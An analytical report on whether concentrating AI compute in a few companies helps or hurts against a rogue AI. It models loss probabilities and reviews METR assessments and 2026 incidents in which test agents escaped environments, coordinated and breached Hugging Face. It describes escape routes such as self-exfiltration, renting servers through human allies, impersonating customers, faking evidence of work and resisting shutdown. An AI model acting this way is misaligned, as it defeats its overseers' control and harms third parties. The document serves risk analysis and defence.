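Both arguments assume that a company controls how its compute is used. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that if AI systems have goals that conflict with humans' and are willing to coordinate, it doesn't matter how many organisations own them. It matters how the AIs' total number and resources compare with the humans'. He is responding to the common view that no AI could take over if many companies and governments had their own AI systems, because the systems would balance one another.

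He directs his objection at people who take comfort in AI being widely spread, but it applies equally to concentrated fleets. A hyperscaler with a quarter of the world's compute adds nothing to the legitimate share if the models it would use for defense join the other side. If a few companies all run copies of the same model, they might lose all the copies at once.

Karnofsky accepts part of the denial argument. He writes that if AIs openly turned on humanity, people could attack or shut down the few places where most servers are. He expects the AIs to prepare for this by securing what he calls a headquarters, where they could work safely. They might persuade or pay human allies to rent servers for them, or impersonate a customer, since cloud providers don't require customers to appear in person. They might also stay on a company's own machines and fake evidence that they were doing its work.

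A rogue AI's headquarters could be small and still run many copies of it. Karnofsky assumes that a human-level AI needs about 10^14 operations per second. An H100's peak 8-bit speed is about 2 × 10^15, enough for 20 copies, so 20,000 H100-equivalents, about 0.1% of the world total at the end of 2025, could run 400,000. The central estimate in the report he drew on is about ten times higher, which would reduce the number to 40,000. Chips also rarely run at their peak speed, so the real number could be much lower. Still, a provider that keeps a rogue AI below 0.1% of world compute may face the equivalent of a large company's workforce.

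Carlsmith raises a related worry about using AI systems to restrain one another. He describes a "global vulnerability condition", in which humanity stays in control only because AIs choose not to seize power or because people succeed in restricting what they can do. He thinks restraining a superintelligent AI would probably take a lot of work by other very capable AIs. If those other AIs also have long-term goals of their own, they could join the one they are supposed to restrain, or each could pursue its own goals separately, which would be bad enough.

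He also suggests ways for defenders to use their compute without having to trust all of it to powerful agents. Much defensive work, such as looking for backdoors in code or judging whether an action is suspicious, doesn't require long-term planning. Defenders could give it to AI systems that have no lasting goals, or to conventional software that people can check. In some areas defense may also be easier than attack, so that less capable systems can hold off a more capable one.

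Carlsmith's essay also helps show that Karnofsky's objection is most serious when defenders run copies of one model. To act together, AIs need a way to coordinate and a reason to do so. Copies of one model are very likely to be aligned or misaligned together, while a model that another company trained with quite different methods is more likely to stay aligned if the first is misaligned. The majority argument therefore depends on how varied the defenders' models are. Ownership figures don't measure this, and ten owners running the same model may be less safe than two owners who each run their own.

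### An exercise in pulling the plug

In 2025, AI experts and people with government experience took part in a scenario exercise in Washington, D.C., based on *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast of rapid AI progress. According to one participant, an AI went rogue in a way nobody could miss, and the players responded by shutting down AI internationally, unplugging all the servers. The shutdown took a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players concluded that they had lost.

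They largely agreed that the surviving AI could find a way to expand, through hacking, manipulation or some method they hadn't thought of. The participant pointed out that the shutdown had also removed every AI that might have competed with the rogue one.

A role-playing game is weak evidence about what a real superintelligence could do, and other players might have judged the same position differently. But the trade-off these players faced exists regardless of what they concluded. Suppose defenders run 99% of the world's AI compute and a rogue AI runs 1%. A general shutdown removes all of the defenders' compute and 99% of the rogue AI's. The rogue AI is left with a hundredth of its original compute, but its share of the compute still running rises from 1% to 100%.

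Denying a rogue AI compute this way also destroys the defenders' majority share of it. That may still be the right choice if the defenders can't trust their own AI systems, or if a hundredfold cut in compute is enough to make the rogue AI harmless. Otherwise, they need to cut off the rogue AI while keeping their own systems running. A cloud provider can't easily do that alone, because it can close accounts but can't tell which model a job is running. It would need help from the customers and developers who know what each job is for.

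### Five holders or five hundred

If defenders control 90% of the compute, the majority argument works about equally well whether five companies or five hundred organisations hold that share. Christiano's own example begins by splitting the stronger side into 99 parts. The five hundred organisations would have as many AI workers in total as the five companies, though they would have to agree to pool chips for the largest projects.

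Denial works very differently in the two worlds. A refused customer can try the next provider, so one careless provider may be enough to let it in. If each provider independently has a 95% chance of recognising and refusing a rogue AI, the chance that all of them do is

0.95^*n*

where *n* is the number of providers. With five providers that comes to 77%. With fifty it is about 8%, and with five hundred it is practically zero. Splitting work gets easier too. If every provider investigates only customers who rent 10,000 H100e or more, a careful customer can get almost 50,000 from five providers, but almost 5 million from five hundred. Shared records and common rules would narrow the gap, though they are easier to arrange among five companies, if those companies can act together in time.

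The real world lies between these two. The hyperscalers own most of the chips, but at the end of 2025 the other 29% came to about 5.8 million H100e, nearly as much as the five leading developers used. Much of that compute was in use or not for rent, but a rogue AI would need very little of it. If all five refused, a huge fleet would be hard to assemble, but their refusal would do much less to stop a small one.

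The case for concentration itself rests mainly on defenders' ability to deny compute to a rogue AI. The majority argument requires legitimate owners to hold a large share of compute, but it matters little whether those owners are few or many. If governments spread new chips among many owners who would also oppose a rogue AI, defenders would keep their majority. But they would lose some of their ability to deny it compute, unless the new owners checked their customers as carefully as the old ones.

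## How does concentration change the chance of a very large loss?

Concentrating compute in fewer companies makes losses rarer and larger, but does not by itself raise defenders' expected loss. The simple model below shows how big this effect can be and which assumptions would cancel or reverse it. Its probabilities are only illustrations, because nobody has data on how often a large AI fleet escapes its owner's control.

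### A model with independent losses

Let holder *i* have a share *sᵢ* of the world's compute, with all the shares adding up to 1. Over some period, say a year, each holder has a probability *p* of losing control of its entire fleet, whether through a break-in, an insider or a misaligned model. The expected loss is each holder's share times *p*, added up over all the holders:

*s₁p* + *s₂p* + … = *p*

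If *p* is 1%, defenders lose 1% of the world's compute on average, whether one company owns all of it or a thousand companies each own a thousandth.

The difference appears in the variance, which measures how far the loss tends to stray from that average. A single holder's loss has variance *p*(1 − *p*), multiplied by the square of its share. If holders fail independently, the variances add up:

variance = *p*(1 − *p*)*H*, where *H* = *s₁*² + *s₂*² + …

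*H* is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration. It is 1 if one holder has everything and 1/*n* if *n* holders have equal shares. The PRA Rulebook requires British banks to calculate *H* for their loans as part of working out how much capital they need against concentration.

With five equal holders and a *p* of 1%, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, and any failure removes at least 20% of the world's compute. Losing a majority takes three failures. There are ten possible trios, each with a probability of about one in a million, so the chance is about 1 in 100,000.

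With 100 equal holders, the chance of at least one failure rises to 63%, but each failure removes only 1% of the total. Losing 20% would take 20 failures in the same year, which is practically impossible if they are independent.

Real holders are far from equal. By Epoch AI's figures, Google has roughly 25%, Meta 11%, CoreWeave 4% and xAI 3%. If the other three hyperscalers have 17%, 12% and 6%, and holders with 1% each make up the remaining 22%, *H* is about 0.13, and Google alone accounts for half of it.

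Only Google is large enough for its failure alone to deprive defenders of 20% of their compute, so the chance of losing that much is about 1.1%, lower than with five equal holders. With eight equal holders, *H* would be almost the same as it is now, but the chance of losing 20% would be only 0.3%, because two would have to fail. *H* is therefore a rough guide to the risk of a very large loss. The Basel Committee's *Studies on credit risk concentration* (2006), a working paper from the international body that sets banking standards, calls the index an ad hoc measure and describes full models of credit risk as preferable when a bank has the data for them.

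### When holders fail together

Independence is the assumption that does most to make dispersal look safe. In a common-mode failure, several holders fail together because they share a cause, such as the same flawed component. If *r* is the correlation between any two holders' failures, the variance becomes

*p*(1 − *p*)[*H* + *r*(1 − *H*)]

The new term covers pairs of different holders. Since the shares add up to 1, the products *sᵢsⱼ* for these pairs add up to 1 − *H*, and each contributes in proportion to *r*. As compute spreads out, *H* falls towards zero, but the variance cannot fall below *p*(1 − *p*)*r*. With an *r* of 0.1, going from the real shares to 100 equal ones cuts the variance by about half, compared with more than 90% if failures were independent.

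Engineers met this problem when they added backup equipment to nuclear power plants. If two backup generators each fail 1% of the time, independently of each other, both fail once in 10,000 occasions. But they may have the same faulty part, or the same technician may have serviced both incorrectly. Engineers often allow for this by assuming that a fraction β of each generator's failures comes from a cause that disables both. If β is 10%, both fail about once in 900 occasions.

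The table applies the same idea to compute. Each holder still has a 1% chance of failure, but in the last two rows a tenth of that risk comes from a cause that makes every holder fail at once. This makes *r* almost exactly 0.1.

| | Five equal holders | Approximate real shares | 100 equal holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H* | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Lose at least 20%, independent failures | 4.9% | 1.1% | practically zero |
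| Lose a majority, independent failures | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500,000 | practically zero |
| Lose at least 20%, a tenth of the risk shared | 4.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Lose a majority, a tenth of the risk shared | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The last row is the most important. If a shared cause can disable every holder, the chance of losing a majority is about 1 in 1,000 however many holders there are. For five equal holders, that is about a hundred times the risk they would face if they failed independently, and spreading the compute across 100 holders doesn't lower it. Getting holders to run different software would reduce this risk more than adding holders would.

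A correlation of 0.1 could come from a single event that can take out every holder, or from some years being more dangerous than others, perhaps because attackers have better tools. In the second case, if *p* varies from year to year (following a beta distribution) with the same average and the same *r*, 100 equal holders have about a 0.7% chance of losing 20% of compute, but only about a 1 in 17,000 chance of losing a majority. The variance is the same in both cases, so to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, defenders would have to know what the shared cause is and how far it reaches.

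Correlations also differ from pair to pair. To help insurers avoid having too many customers on the same cloud, Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, use a more general version of the formula that gives each provider its own volatility and each pair of providers its own correlation. They apply it only to ordinary losses. For catastrophes, they assume that all of a provider's customers go down together and check whether the insurer could survive. They don't assign a probability to such events because they think they are too rare for anyone to estimate it accurately. The probability of a rogue AI catastrophe is even harder to estimate, which is a good reason to use the table to compare arrangements and ignore its absolute numbers.

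Evidence from banking suggests that shared causes of loss deserve more attention than they usually get. The Basel Committee working paper distinguishes "name concentration" (large loans to particular borrowers) from "sector concentration" (many loans exposed to the same part of the economy). For a typical bank with a medium or large loan book, name concentration added 2–8% to a standard measure of extreme losses. Sector concentration raised the capital needed to absorb extreme losses by 20–40%.

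These percentages don't carry over to compute, where large individual shares matter much more. Such a bank has a great many loans, and no borrower has a quarter of the total. But the paper also gives an example of how easily people miss a shared cause. In the 1980s, banks in Texas and Oklahoma lent heavily to both energy companies and commercial property developers. These looked like different businesses, but local demand for property depended on oil, and the banks suffered severe losses on both. Two cloud providers with different owners could likewise depend on the same chip firmware or the same supplier.

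### Are small holders easier to take over?

So far, every holder has had the same *p*. A large company can spend more on security, so spreading compute among smaller ones may raise the average *p* and therefore the expected loss. If 100 small holders each have a 5% chance of failure, defenders can expect to lose 5% of the world's compute, five times as much as with five large holders at 1%.

The chance of a very large loss rises much more slowly with the small holders' *p*. Even if *p* is 5%, the 100 small holders together have only about a 1 in 10 million chance of losing 20% of the world's compute, assuming their failures are independent. Their *p* would have to reach nearly 14% to match the five large holders' 4.9% chance. Defenders who care about the average loss should therefore prefer the large holders if they are even slightly more secure, but those who mainly fear losing 20% of the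 world's compute should prefer the small holders unless their security is very poor or they all have the same weakness.

European regulators found a similar trade-off when they studied financial firms moving to the cloud. Asensio, Bouveret and Harris (2021), in *Cloud outsourcing and financial stability risks*, modelled 20 firms that either ran their own systems, with independent outages, or shared a handful of cloud providers. They counted an outage as systemic when at least three firms were down together (the article's table of parameters gives four). On the published parameters, each firm is down about 0.23% of the time either way. But systemic events were about a thousand times as likely with the cloud.

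The factor of a thousand is consistent with the factor of 14 because they measure different things. If the cloud providers were a thousand times as reliable, systemic events would be about as rare as they were without the cloud. Making the separate firms only ten times less reliable would have much the same effect, because the chance that three fail together would rise a thousandfold. Both results assume that the firms fail independently, and Asensio and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption makes the cloud look worse by comparison. Their data also cover accidental outages, and the cloud figures come from a single provider, so they are weak evidence of how well cloud providers or separate firms resist an attack.

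An attacker would not choose holders at random, although the model assumes random choice. A column on VoxEU argues that specialist cloud providers have better security and staff than banks could afford on their own, but that their size makes them much more valuable targets. It says outsourcing to the cloud "lowers volatility and fattens the tails", meaning small failures become less common and the rare large ones more damaging. It also expresses doubt that any organisation, however careful, can keep out a determined and well-resourced adversary or stop a disgruntled employee.

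How much more secure a large holder needs to be than a small one depends on what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants as much compute as possible for its effort, security has to grow at least in proportion to size. Google has 25 times as much compute as a holder with 1%, so it would be the better target even if it were 20 times as hard to break into. An attacker that only needs a foothold would look for the weakest holder instead, and it would have more to choose from if there were a hundred holders.

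Both calculations change if the attacker can reuse its work. A method that defeats one small holder may defeat fifty others with the same software with almost no extra work. One argument for dispersal, made in the VoxEU column, is that firms running their own systems tend to build them differently, and this variety gives them "some herd immunity". A hundred companies that buy the same equipment and run the same management software would get little of this protection.

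### Losing part of a fleet, or losing it for an hour

A breach may not reach a holder's whole fleet. Suppose each of the five equal holders divides its fleet into 20 isolated compartments, each with 1% of the world's compute, and a breach reaches only one of them. The chance of some loss is still 4.9%, but the expected loss falls from 1% to 0.05%. Defenders could lose at most 5%, if every company were breached once.

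On these assumptions, five well-divided companies do better than 100 separate ones with the same security, because attackers have fewer ways in and each break-in does no more damage. This advantage depends on the isolation holding. If one breach in ten escapes its compartment and spreads through the whole fleet, the chance of losing 20% would be about 0.5%. That is a tenth of the risk without compartments, so even imperfect isolation is well worth having. But isolation between machines would do little against a misaligned model that the company itself had installed in every compartment.

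The loss is also much smaller if a provider regains control in ten minutes rather than a week. In the cloud model of Asensio and colleagues, a provider's outage has a 24% chance of ending each hour, so 11% of outages last more than eight hours (0.76⁸). Doubling the hourly chance to 48% cuts this to 0.5%, whereas halving the number of outages would only halve the number of long ones. Asensio and colleagues therefore found that faster repair helps more than fewer outages when only long outages cause systemic harm.

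The same should be true of a compute holder if a rogue AI needs time to do serious damage with a stolen fleet. It would be less true if the AI needed only minutes, for example to copy itself elsewhere. Repair could also be much slower than in the data, which cover accidental faults, because a rogue AI might try to stop engineers from regaining control.

Asensio and colleagues also tested a backup that let each firm switch instantly to a second provider. A systemic event then required two providers to fail at once, and the risk fell to about what it had been without the cloud. Defenders could similarly arrange in advance to move essential work to another company's chips. They could then still respond, but the backup wouldn't recover the lost fleet from whoever controlled it, and it would work less well if both companies had the same vulnerability. Companies may not arrange backups unprompted,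 since each would pay for its own while everyone shared the benefit.

### How much compute is dangerous to lose?

If harm grows in proportion to the compute lost, only the expected loss matters, and concentration makes no difference unless it changes *p*. But harm may jump once the loss passes a threshold, and then whether concentration helps or hurts can depend on where that threshold is.

Whether the 100 equal holders are safer than the five depends on how large a loss counts as a disaster. With independent failures and a *p* of 1%, the five have a 4.9% chance of any failure, which would lose at least 20% of compute. The hundred have a 63% chance of losing at least 1%, a 7.9% chance of losing at least 3%, and a 1.8% chance of losing at least 4%, so the crossover lies between 3% and 4%. The hundred are much safer if disaster means losing 20%, but much worse if losing 1% is enough.

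Spreading compute across more holders makes the total loss more likely to be close to the average. This lowers the chance of a very large loss if the average is safely below the dangerous level, and raises it if the average is above that level. Suppose a rogue AI is so capable that each holder has a 30% chance of losing its fleet (*p* = 0.3). The chance of losing at least 20% of compute is then 83% with five holders and 99% with a hundred, so defenders are more likely to avoid a loss that large if compute is concentrated.

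Two of the dangers already discussed require very different amounts of compute. The headquarters Karnofsky describes might need only about 0.1% of the world's compute. If that much is enough to cause a catastrophe, a rogue AI could get it from any one holder in the model, so a few well-guarded companies are safer than many. The majority argument fails only when a rogue AI controls about as much compute as its opponents do, and spreading compute across more holders protects better against that, as long as the holders don't fail together.

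The second danger also depends on whether the lost chips are switched off or taken over. If half the world's compute is switched off, defenders still control all of what remains. If a rogue AI takes over that half, it has as much compute as the defenders.

Lowering the threshold for a very large loss can make concentration safer than dispersal, and so can weaker security among small holders. The threshold seems more important. Small holders' security would need to be many times weaker before they were more likely to lose a fifth of the world's compute, but with a threshold of 1% they are the worse choice even when their security is just as good. Correlation removes much of dispersal's advantage against very large losses, but it doesn't make a hundred holders more likely than five to lose a majority.

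## Would a rogue AI most likely arise inside the largest compute holders?

The first rogue AI capable of serious damage would probably arise inside a frontier developer, but not all frontier developers are large compute holders. Google, Meta and SpaceX own most of the chips their AI labs use, so a rogue model from one of those labs would start inside a large holder. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs, so a rogue model from either would start on hardware owned by a company such as Microsoft or Amazon.

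In both cases the rogue AI would start on compute that the majority argument counts as the defenders'. It would not need to rent chips under a false name, so the customer checks that the denial argument relies on would not apply to it.

### Why the leading developers are a likely origin

Frontier developers have the most capable models before anyone else, and some of those models never leave the company. During testing, developers also switch off some safeguards to measure what the underlying model can do.

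Models are also doing more and more of these companies' research. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's internal AI research and development by September 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, researchers' spending on coding agents has been doubling about once a month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An agent that does research needs permission to read code, start experiments and use clusters of machines, and these permissions would also be useful to a rogue AI.

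A rogue AI that arises inside a company could keep running there or move elsewhere. METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an Anthropic risk report that listed nine ways a model could create the conditions for a catastrophe. These include a persistent rogue deployment inside the company and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out and operates on its own. Staying would keep the model close to powerful hardware, but it would have to hide from the people who run it. If it left, it would escape their supervision but need to find new chips, which cloud providers could still refuse to provide.

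### What METR found at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides the broadest evidence on whether this could happen. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, along with confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust.

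METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes "robust" more concrete. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. They could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

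The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

METR openly describes some important limits of the report. Any company could withdraw silently before it approved the release of its confidential information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. Participants could redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR stands by its conclusions.

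These limits are more likely to have made the report understate the risk than overstate it. Its finding that small rogue deployments were plausible is therefore probably more reliable than its finding that robust ones were out of reach.

The second finding has also had more time to go out of date. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and it tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. It had apparently not published a new four-company assessment by early December, and its autumn reviews of risk reports covered only Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

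Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used less evidence in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* than the four-company assessment did, relying solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure, which is another reason to doubt that the spring finding still holds.

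### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environments. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an internal research model, which was running with reduced safeguards and which the company never intended to release.

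The agents were supposed to work separately, but they communicated, divided up tasks and pooled the computing power of separate test runs. About 1,200 agents communicated, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

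This group of agents was large, but it probably used very little of OpenAI's compute. If each agent kept one H100-equivalent busy, the group used about 0.07% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. That estimate may well be too high, because a chip can serve several agents at once. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, expects groups hundreds of times larger if companies automate AI research. At one H100-equivalent per agent, a group 300 times larger would need about a fifth of OpenAI's 2025 compute.

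The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says this cluster supported its virtual machines, the simulated computers in which agents act. The accelerators that ran the model may have been elsewhere, so this access is weaker evidence about the security of OpenAI's accelerator fleet than it first appears. The access is still serious, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents reached credentials for several internal systems. OpenAI says the events did not affect customer data or its products.

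OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face announced a breach on July 16. The next day, Forlini writes, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and it found that its agents were responsible on July 20. During that week, an outsider would have counted OpenAI's compute towards the legitimate share, but OpenAI could not oppose the agents because it did not know they had escaped.

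Once OpenAI found out, it stopped the test runs and quarantined the model's weights (its trained parameters). Nothing in its account suggests that the agents could keep the runs going after that. This fits METR's finding from the spring that agents could start something without permission but could not make it survive a determined shutdown. But OpenAI's agents had already done a lot of damage by then, so how quickly a company notices may matter as much as whether it can stop the agents once it does.

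### Were these agents really rogue?

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six involved in these incidents, four of them involving the same organisation. These models, too, were running without the safeguards that customers get. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

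The Anthropic cases are weaker evidence of a danger to compute. An error had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the instructions said they were not. The first three cases involved three models, which treated the real systems as part of the exercise for most of each run. The oldest model carried on after recognising that its target was real. The second noticed signs that it was on the real internet but dismissed them, and the newest stopped. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to the company's sensitive internal systems.

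In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound like a person and obscures more important issues. The objection has some force here because a rogue AI, as defined earlier, pursues its own ends, and most of these agents were trying to complete or cheat on a test that a human had given them. At OpenAI, some went further and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group, while others refused to join in.

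A model's motive for taking over a cluster may not matter much to the compute holder at first, since the holder has lost control of the cluster either way. Motive matters more afterwards, because a model whose only goal is to pass a test has less reason to resist being switched off than one with long-term plans.

Axios reports that Meta has made a similar disclosure. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

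The list shows that dangerous behaviour does arise inside the leading developers, but it is not a measure of how much arises elsewhere. Large developers keep transcripts of their tests, and several have now searched them. A hobbyist with an open-weight model probably does neither. Victims may also fail to notice an intrusion. For example, the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected theirs.

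### The rival origins

A rogue AI could also start from an open-weight model, stolen weights, a smaller developer's model or an agent that a customer runs. These possibilities differ in how capable the model would be and in who could stop it.

| Origin | Likely capability | Chips it would start on | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | highest | the developer's own or rented fleet | the developer or the owner of the chips |
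| Open-weight model | about four to seven months behind | anyone's | whoever runs that copy |
| Stolen weights | up to the highest | the thief's own, rented or hacked machines | whoever operates those machines, if they notice |
| Smaller developer | usually lower | a small fleet or rented machines | the developer or its provider |
| Customer's agent | that of released models | a cloud or the developer's servers | the customer, the developer or the provider |

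Open-weight models look like the most serious rival, mainly because they are not far behind closed models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that they had trailed the best closed models by about four months in general capability since January. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. If that gap holds, by early 2027 open-weight models could match the closed models of July 2026. Matching OpenAI's internal model might take longer, because the company never released it. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

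A six-month delay still matters if developers use it to fix the weaknesses their own models have found. It matters less if frontier models become so dangerous that even last year's version could cause a catastrophe. The number of people running models would then matter more than who had the best one, and the most likely source of a rogue AI might no longer be a leading developer. The first open-weight copies to go rogue might have little compute, but no single company could withdraw them all.

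If a frontier model's weights were stolen, the model could run outside its developer's control, as open-weight models do. This is more likely if developers protect weights poorly, or if a model can copy itself out. The thief would still need somewhere to run the model, so careful cloud providers would help. Stolen access is a much smaller problem, because the developer can cancel a stolen key but not a stolen copy of the weights, and the model never leaves the developer's chosen machines. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense, and METR (2026) says they ran up a substantial bill.

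A smaller developer would have fewer staff to supervise its models and perhaps weaker security, but its models would usually be less capable because it has less compute to train them. That gap could matter less if better training methods, or AI systems that do research, greatly reduced the compute needed to build a dangerous model.

Customers run far more varied tasks than a developer can test in advance. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes a case during the summer in which a Claude agent engaged in social engineering (manipulating people to gain access) during tests that the UK AI Security Institute had permitted. The tester was a government body, but a company or a criminal could also run a model under conditions its developer had not foreseen.

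However, ordinary customers usually get a model with its safeguards on. OpenAI found that, on the hacking test behind the July incident, running a model with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and half for inference. If the reduction applied to all inference, and the two halves ran similar tasks, almost all the incidents would come from research and development.

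Neither condition is likely to hold exactly. The hundredfold figure comes from one test, and customers who build their own agents may not use ChatGPT's software or instructions. Internal work varies a lot, and OpenAI already monitored much of it before July. But even a tenfold difference would make a rogue AI more likely to arise from internal use than from customer use, especially since the most capable models reach customers last.

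### One model, many copies

All copies of a model have the same weights, so if training has given the model a harmful tendency, they all have it. Running copies with more providers therefore does not make their failures independent.

Epoch AI notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude, for example, to their own customers. Anthropic uses three families of chips, with Amazon's Trainium2 probably making up about half its fleet by power at the end of 2025. Using different chips protects against some common-mode failures, since a flaw in Nvidia's software might not affect the Amazon and Google chips, but it offers almost no protection against a flaw in Claude's weights.

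Copies that share weights do not behave identically, because each has different instructions and sees different things. In the July incident, about 500 of the 1,200 agents that communicated did not go on to attack Hugging Face, and a few tried to stop the others. But the agents also adopted goals from one another. OpenAI describes one that had doubts about an unauthorised action, paused, and then went ahead when another agent told it to. Contact between copies can therefore make their behaviour more correlated than shared weights alone would.

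Having the problem in a single set of weights helps the developer, which knows what to look for once it identifies the faulty model and can try to replace it everywhere. OpenAI could quarantine its research model because it had not released the model. Withdrawing a model from several clouds may require the cloud providers' help, since, as Epoch AI points out, a developer may lack operational control over the compute that providers use to serve its models. Withdrawal would also cut off all customers at once, including any who were using the model to defend themselves.

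### How much compute would be exposed?

Developers' compute usage is a better starting point than ownership for estimating the exposure from a misaligned model. Ownership figures would overstate the exposure from a Google DeepMind model, since DeepMind uses only part of Google's fleet, and would put the exposure from an OpenAI model close to zero. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used an estimated 11–15% of running compute, Google DeepMind 10–13% and Anthropic 7–10%, depending on how quickly buyers installed their chips.

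Even these figures are too high for a single model, since a developer runs several at once and uses part of its compute to train others. If one OpenAI model had handled all the inference on the company's own allocation, it would have run on about half of that compute, or 5–7% of the world total. Microsoft's separate service for OpenAI models could add up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet, bringing the total to 8–11%. Anthropic's figure already includes the clouds' Claude services, which Epoch AI puts at about 10% of its compute.

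A very large loss looks less likely when compute is counted by developer instead of by owner. Assume again that each of the five leading developers has an independent 1% chance of losing all the compute it uses. No single failure would take 20% of the world's compute, so a loss of that size would require at least two developers to fail together. The chance of that is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,000, compared with about 1.1% when counting by owner.

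That comparison may not hold. Developers that train models in similar ways could produce similar flaws, and agents from different companies could influence one another the way OpenAI's agents influenced each other. If OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest users, also grew to use half the world's compute, split evenly between them, one developer's failure could expose 25% of it.

Exposed compute is not necessarily lost, because the compute a model runs on can differ from the compute it controls. A model that answers customers' questions may run on hundreds of thousands of H100e without being able to choose what runs there next. If it proves misaligned, its developer can stop trusting its answers and load a different model on the same chips. A research agent may run on only a few chips but have permission to start jobs on thousands more. It would fully control those chips only if it could keep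 its jobs running after the developer tried to stop them.

Defenders can lose the use of compute without a rogue AI gaining control of it. If defenders hold all the world's compute and discover that a model running on 11% of it is misaligned, they can rely on only 89% until they replace the model. The rogue AI might control almost none of the other 11%, or it might use its permissions to control chips it had never run on.

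The research half of a developer's compute is therefore more worrying than the half that serves customers, even though serving customers probably involves far more copies of the model. OpenAI's research half was about 870,000 H100e at the end of 2025, or 5–7% of the compute then running worldwide. Agents did not control all of that compute, but they will have permission to use more of it as they manage more of the research.

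## How much of a cloud provider can one breach or fault reach?

One stolen key or bad setting can affect a cloud provider's customers worldwide, even if the provider keeps its data centres well separated. In the best-documented cases, the damage was stolen data or hours of lost service. None of the cases below shows an outsider taking lasting control of an accelerator fleet. One flaw might have let an attacker direct other customers' machines, but a researcher reported it and Microsoft fixed it, apparently before any attacker used it.

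The kind of access an intruder gains matters as much as how far the breach extends. An intruder who can only read data might steal a model's weights, but would still need chips to run them. Stopping a service takes chips away from defenders but doesn't give the intruder any. An intruder would have to control what the provider's machines run to make their compute available to a rogue AI.

| Case | What it reached | How long it lasted | What ended it | What it allowed |
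|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen Microsoft signing key (Storm-0558), 2023 | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | at least six weeks | Microsoft invalidated the key | reading data |
| ChaosDB flaw at Microsoft, 2021 | databases of several thousand customers | possibly two years | a warning from researchers, then new keys | reading and changing data |
| Entra ID flaw at Microsoft, 2025 | potentially almost every customer organisation | three days after the report | a patch | potentially directing machines |
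| Google Cloud fault, June 2025 | every region | 40 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes | an off switch built in advance | stopping service |
| AWS fault, October 2025 | mainly one region | about 14.5 hours | manual repair | stopping service |

### How one key opened so many mailboxes

When someone signs in to a cloud service, the provider's identity system issues a token, a short piece of data that identifies the user, and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Each service lets the user in if the signature is valid, so anyone who steals the key can forge tokens and sign in as other users. Keeping regions separate doesn't protect against a stolen key if services in every region accept it.

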